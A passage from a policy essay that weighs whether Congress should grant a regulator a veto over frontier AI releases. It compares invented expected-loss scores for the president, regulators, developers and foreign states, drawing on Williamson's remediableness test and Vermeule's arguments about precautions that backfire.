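| Chance that the limits fail | How long the limits on similar powers lasted, especially in emergencies |

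Counting frontier releases in 2026 would probably put the president's share below 25%, because the government is known to have stopped only one, Anthropic's in June. But officials are most likely to intervene over the most powerful models, which matter most for concentration risk. In *Locked Down*, an essay on how governments take control of powerful technology, Leicht expects much more intervention whether or not Congress passes a law. He says the administration often half-reverses its hurried measures, but "something usually sticks". If the president's share under withholding were 50% and the developer's 40%, withholding would score 8.45. Pressure that strong would probably raise the president's share under a bounded grant too, so the analyst would have to redo both columns.

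The historical record on *q* is mixed. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let both houses of Congress end a presidential emergency by a vote the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not act this way, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to end an emergency. An emergency President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later. By contrast, the Treasury's power to buy troubled assets, which Congress granted in the panic of October 2008, ended two years later, on the last date the law allowed.

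Two cases are too few to estimate a percentage. A researcher could list the emergency powers that Congress has granted with limits since 1945 and count how many still had those limits after ten years. The result would be only a rough guide to whether limits on an AI regulator would last, but it would be better than a guess.

### Williamson's test for a better alternative

In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson sets out a test for proposals to replace a flawed arrangement, which he calls the remediableness criterion. The critic must describe a feasible alternative that people could actually put in place and that would still be better after counting the cost of switching. Showing that the existing arrangement works badly is not enough. Until someone describes such an alternative, Williamson thinks, social scientists should come to terms with the existing arrangement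 instead of denouncing it.

In the invented comparison, moving from withholding to a bounded grant reduces the expected loss by 2.98. The move passes the test only if making it adds less risk than that. One danger is that Congress sets out to write a bounded grant and, after months of lobbying, passes a broad one. If the chance of this is *b*, the expected loss from trying is:

4.10 × (1 − *b*) + 7.44 × *b* = 4.10 + 3.34*b*

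Trying is therefore worthwhile unless *b* is above 89%. The threshold is this high because a broad grant is only slightly worse than withholding. If the broad regulator's loss were 15 instead of 7.2, a broad grant would score 12.9, and trying would be worthwhile only if *b* were below 34%.

Feasibility is a harder test for supporters of the veto. A bounded grant needs judges who can follow technical evidence, testers the companies do not control, and a Congress that will let the power expire. If any of these is missing, the bounded grant is partly an ideal too. Opponents face the same difficulty when they propose an industry of a hundred equal developers, because nobody has shown how the ninety or so newcomers would pay for frontier training.

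The test favours whatever arrangement already exists. It puts the burden of proof on people who want to create a veto in Washington, but on people who want to abolish one in Brussels, where the Commission has been able to restrict models since August 2026. An arrangement may also survive only because the people who benefit from it can block any replacement. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out unrealistic alternatives than for showing that the present arrangement is good.

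In his Nobel lecture, Williamson added that a cost affects the choice only if it differs between the alternatives. For example, if the difficulty of understanding AI raises every holder's loss by 3, each option's total also rises by 3, because the shares add up to 100%, and the ranking doesn't change.

### Vermeule on precautions that backfire

Withholding a power is a precaution, and precautions can create risks of their own. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2013), Adrian Vermeule argues that constitutions should aim for the best level of official abuse, which is above zero, because some abuse is unavoidable in a government strong enough to restrain both powerful private actors and its own officials.

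Vermeule begins the chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism* with the best case he can make for the opposing view. John Marshall, later Chief Justice of the United States, described people in the 1780s for whom the possibility of abuse was "a conclusive argument against" granting a power. This is almost exactly the fourth premise of the argument for withholding. The philosopher David Hume advised that in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". Hume did not think everyone was a knave, but it makes sense to plan for a bad official if he does more harm than a good one does good.

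Harvard Law School's summary of the book describes this approach as acting as if officials who could abuse a power were certain to do so. In the invented comparison, that means setting the chance of abuse at 100%. If we treat only officials as knaves, both at home and abroad, withholding scores 26.75 and the bounded grant 35.25, so withholding wins. If we treat company executives as knaves too, the scores are 56 and 46.5, and the bounded grant wins again. Hume's advice supports withholding only if we apply it to governments but not to companies.

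The chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule's reply to the precautionary view, draws on the dispute over whether the proposed US Constitution should forbid a standing army in peacetime. Opponents of the Constitution wanted the ban because a tyrant might use such an army. Alexander Hamilton answered that the ban would be futile, since a frightened government would raise troops anyway, and that it would expose the country to invasion. Worse, he argued, if fear of a national army led people to reject the Constitution, the states would become rivals, each with its own army and a stronger ruler to command it.

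All three replies apply to the veto. Withholding it is futile to the extent that the president can stop a model with an export-control letter. Withholding it also reduces the danger from a regulator but increases the danger from developers. And it might eventually increase official power, if a crisis led Congress to grant a much broader veto in a hurry.

Vermeule also replies that abuses can be corrected after they happen. In 1928 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the power to tax was "not the power to destroy while this Court sits". An AI company could similarly ask a judge to overturn an abusive refusal. This works less well for abuses that are hard to prove, such as a threat made by phone.

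The same numbers illustrate Vermeule's argument. Compared with a bounded grant, withholding removes an expected loss of 1.2 from the regulator, but it adds 2.0 from the developer, about 1.6 from the president and 0.6 from the foreign state, roughly 4.2 in total. Someone who counts only the reduced risk from the regulator will think withholding is obviously safer.

Vermeule's reasoning also counts against the bounded grant, because limits can backfire too. He criticises legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's proposal that emergency powers lapse unless ever larger majorities of Congress renew them. Legislators who know that a power will probably lapse may grant it more carelessly. Close monitoring may drive honest people out of public service and leave the dishonest ones. In a crisis, judges who fear the consequences of stopping the president tend to find authority for what he has done in almost any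 relevant statute, which is a reason to put *q* well above zero.

An opponent of the veto could accept all of this and still want a flat rule against granting it, because frightened legislators weigh risks badly. Vermeule replies that while some people overreact to terrorism, others overreact to notorious government abuses. A rule against granting the power corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse.

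In his mostly critical review *A Fox in the Hedges*, Jonathan Turley (2015) objects that Vermeule never explains how much weight each risk should get, so Vermeule's analysis often seems subjective and sometimes seems to assume its conclusion. Turley tests the analysis on recess appointments, which let a president fill some posts without the Senate's approval while the Senate is away. In 2013 an appeals court forbade them during breaks within a session, partly to keep presidents from gaining power.

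Vermeule thought the ruling would leave important posts empty and might provoke a president into claiming even more power. As one alternative, he suggested allowing the appointments in breaks of about ten days or longer, and the Supreme Court set a similar threshold in 2014. But Turley thinks Vermeule reached his view partly because he worries little about presidents gaining power. Anyone who sees growing presidential power as a threat to the whole constitutional system would weigh the risks differently.

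Turley is right that Vermeule's method cannot determine how much weight to give each risk. Vermeule claims only that it filters out arguments that consider a single risk. That includes the argument for withholding safety powers when it considers only the danger of an abusive regulator.

### Six errors and their signs

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| An ideal regulator | The analyst describes the agency's duties and says nothing about its staff, budget or record |
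| An ideal market | The analyst relies on competition without showing that customers could leave or that rivals could catch up |
| A missing holder | The shares add up to less than 100%, or nobody in particular decides if Congress withholds the power |
| Allied holders counted apart | One holder can dismiss, pay or supply another |
| One moment taken for all time | The estimates have no dates |
| Safety benefits in the power score | A regulator gets a lower concentration risk because it would prevent accidents |

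Amodei's favourite comparison is the Federal Aviation Administration, which has helped make flying very safe. But the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A supporter who thinks only of the agency's successes may assign a broad regulator the same loss as a bounded one. In the example, the broad grant would then score 3.80 and look like the best option, so the limits would seem pointless.

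Critics choose their comparisons just as selectively. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a comparison with the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Neither the FAA nor the DMV is much of a guide to the agency Congress would create.

Williamson encountered a version of the comparison with an ideal market in 1966, when he was advising the US Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. They were preparing a case against the bicycle maker Schwinn, which restricted how its franchised dealers could sell. The lawyers treated the restrictions as harmful because they departed from ordinary competition. Williamson thought the franchise system might depend on them to work. The lawyers won in the Supreme Court, but the Court effectively reversed itself a decade later.

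In the AI example, withholding still scores a loss of 3.83 even if the developer's loss is zero, because the president and the foreign state remain possible holders of power.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) omits a holder of power. It calls on Americans to "demand safer systems" but doesn't name anyone who could make a developer supply them. If Congress withholds the veto, Americans who want to use Anthropic's best model will still need Anthropic's permission. Omitting the president is a similar mistake. Leaving him out of only the withholding column cuts its total from 7.08 to 4.45, almost the same as the bounded grant's total.

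Overlooking an alliance can change the result more than any other error. If the president controls the bounded regulator completely, the two together hold 70% of the decisions at the president's loss of 10.5, so the total rises to 9.20 and withholding wins. Hot Air warns of a different alliance, between the evaluators and Anthropic. If the regulator merely did what the developer wanted, their joint share would be 85% at a loss of 5, and the total would be 5.90. But a captured regulator could also block the developer's rivals, and withholding wins if that raises the regulator and developer's joint loss above about 6.4.

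Alliances can also form without a veto. If the president and the developer work together after Congress withholds the veto, and the developer's loss rises to match the president's, withholding scores 10.65. An analyst who suspects that American officials and companies will collude has to apply that suspicion to every option.

The result can also reverse over time. Suppose the limits on the regulator have a 5% chance of failing each year and nobody restores them. By the tenth year, the chance that they have failed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which is just past the 38% threshold. But if the developer's loss has doubled to 10 by then, the threshold is 64%, and the bounded grant is still the better option. Analysts should therefore date their estimates and say when they will revise them.

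The last error is easy to make because the veto exists for safety. Preventing a deadly accident would be an excellent reason to grant the veto, but causing an accident does not give a developer lasting power. thezvi calls even the safety standards that Anthropic wants its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate". That is a reason to expect more accidents, which should be assessed separately from power, along with the harm from delaying useful models, such as ones that help find new medicines. Accidents affect the power score only if they lead to something like a hasty grant of power.

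### Do the numbers only dress up prior views?

A sceptic could say that the arithmetic only disguises people's preferences, because they can choose numbers that give the answer they want. Someone who dislikes regulators can set the developer's loss at 1 and *q* at 20%, while someone who dislikes companies can set the loss at 5. Vermeule admits that under real uncertainty, probabilities can be "ungrounded hunches". Williamson described a similar problem in economics, where people used transaction costs to explain any outcome after the fact. He thought the remedy was to make predictions that evidence could contradict.

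The sceptic is right that no real comparison of these options can justify more than one significant figure, so a gap like the one between 7.08 and 7.44 means nothing. But someone who says that officials would abuse a veto and that companies can be trusted has also estimated how likely and how serious each abuse would be, and leaving out the numbers only makes those estimates harder to check.

A comparison also needs less information than the sceptic assumes. Williamson notes that comparing alternatives removes the need for absolute measures. If we double every loss in the example, the totals double but the order and the thresholds stay the same, so nobody has to know what a severity of 40 means. With the other figures unchanged, the bounded grant is preferable as long as its regulator's expected loss is below about 7, or 1.4 times the developer's. People can use evidence to argue about whether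 a limited agency is more than 1.4 times as dangerous as a developer with the same final say.

Sometimes the estimates are too uncertain to show which option is better. Suppose the developer's loss could be anywhere from 1 to 10, the president's from 5 to 15, and *q* from 0 to 50%. Withholding scores 3.1 and the bounded grant 6.45 under the values that most favour withholding. Under the values that least favour it, withholding scores 11.45 and the bounded grant 5.8. An analyst with ranges this wide should report that the comparison does not yet favour either option.

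Choosing the option with the least bad worst case doesn't help here, because the president has some chance of having the final say under all three options, so the worst case is always a severity of 70.

A supporter and an opponent of the veto can work together to make cheating harder. They first agree on the holders and the formula. Each then writes down a range for every estimate, with reasons, before either calculates a total. They can revise their figures afterwards, but must say what new fact or argument changed their minds. If someone revised an estimate only because of the total, the sceptic was right about that estimate.
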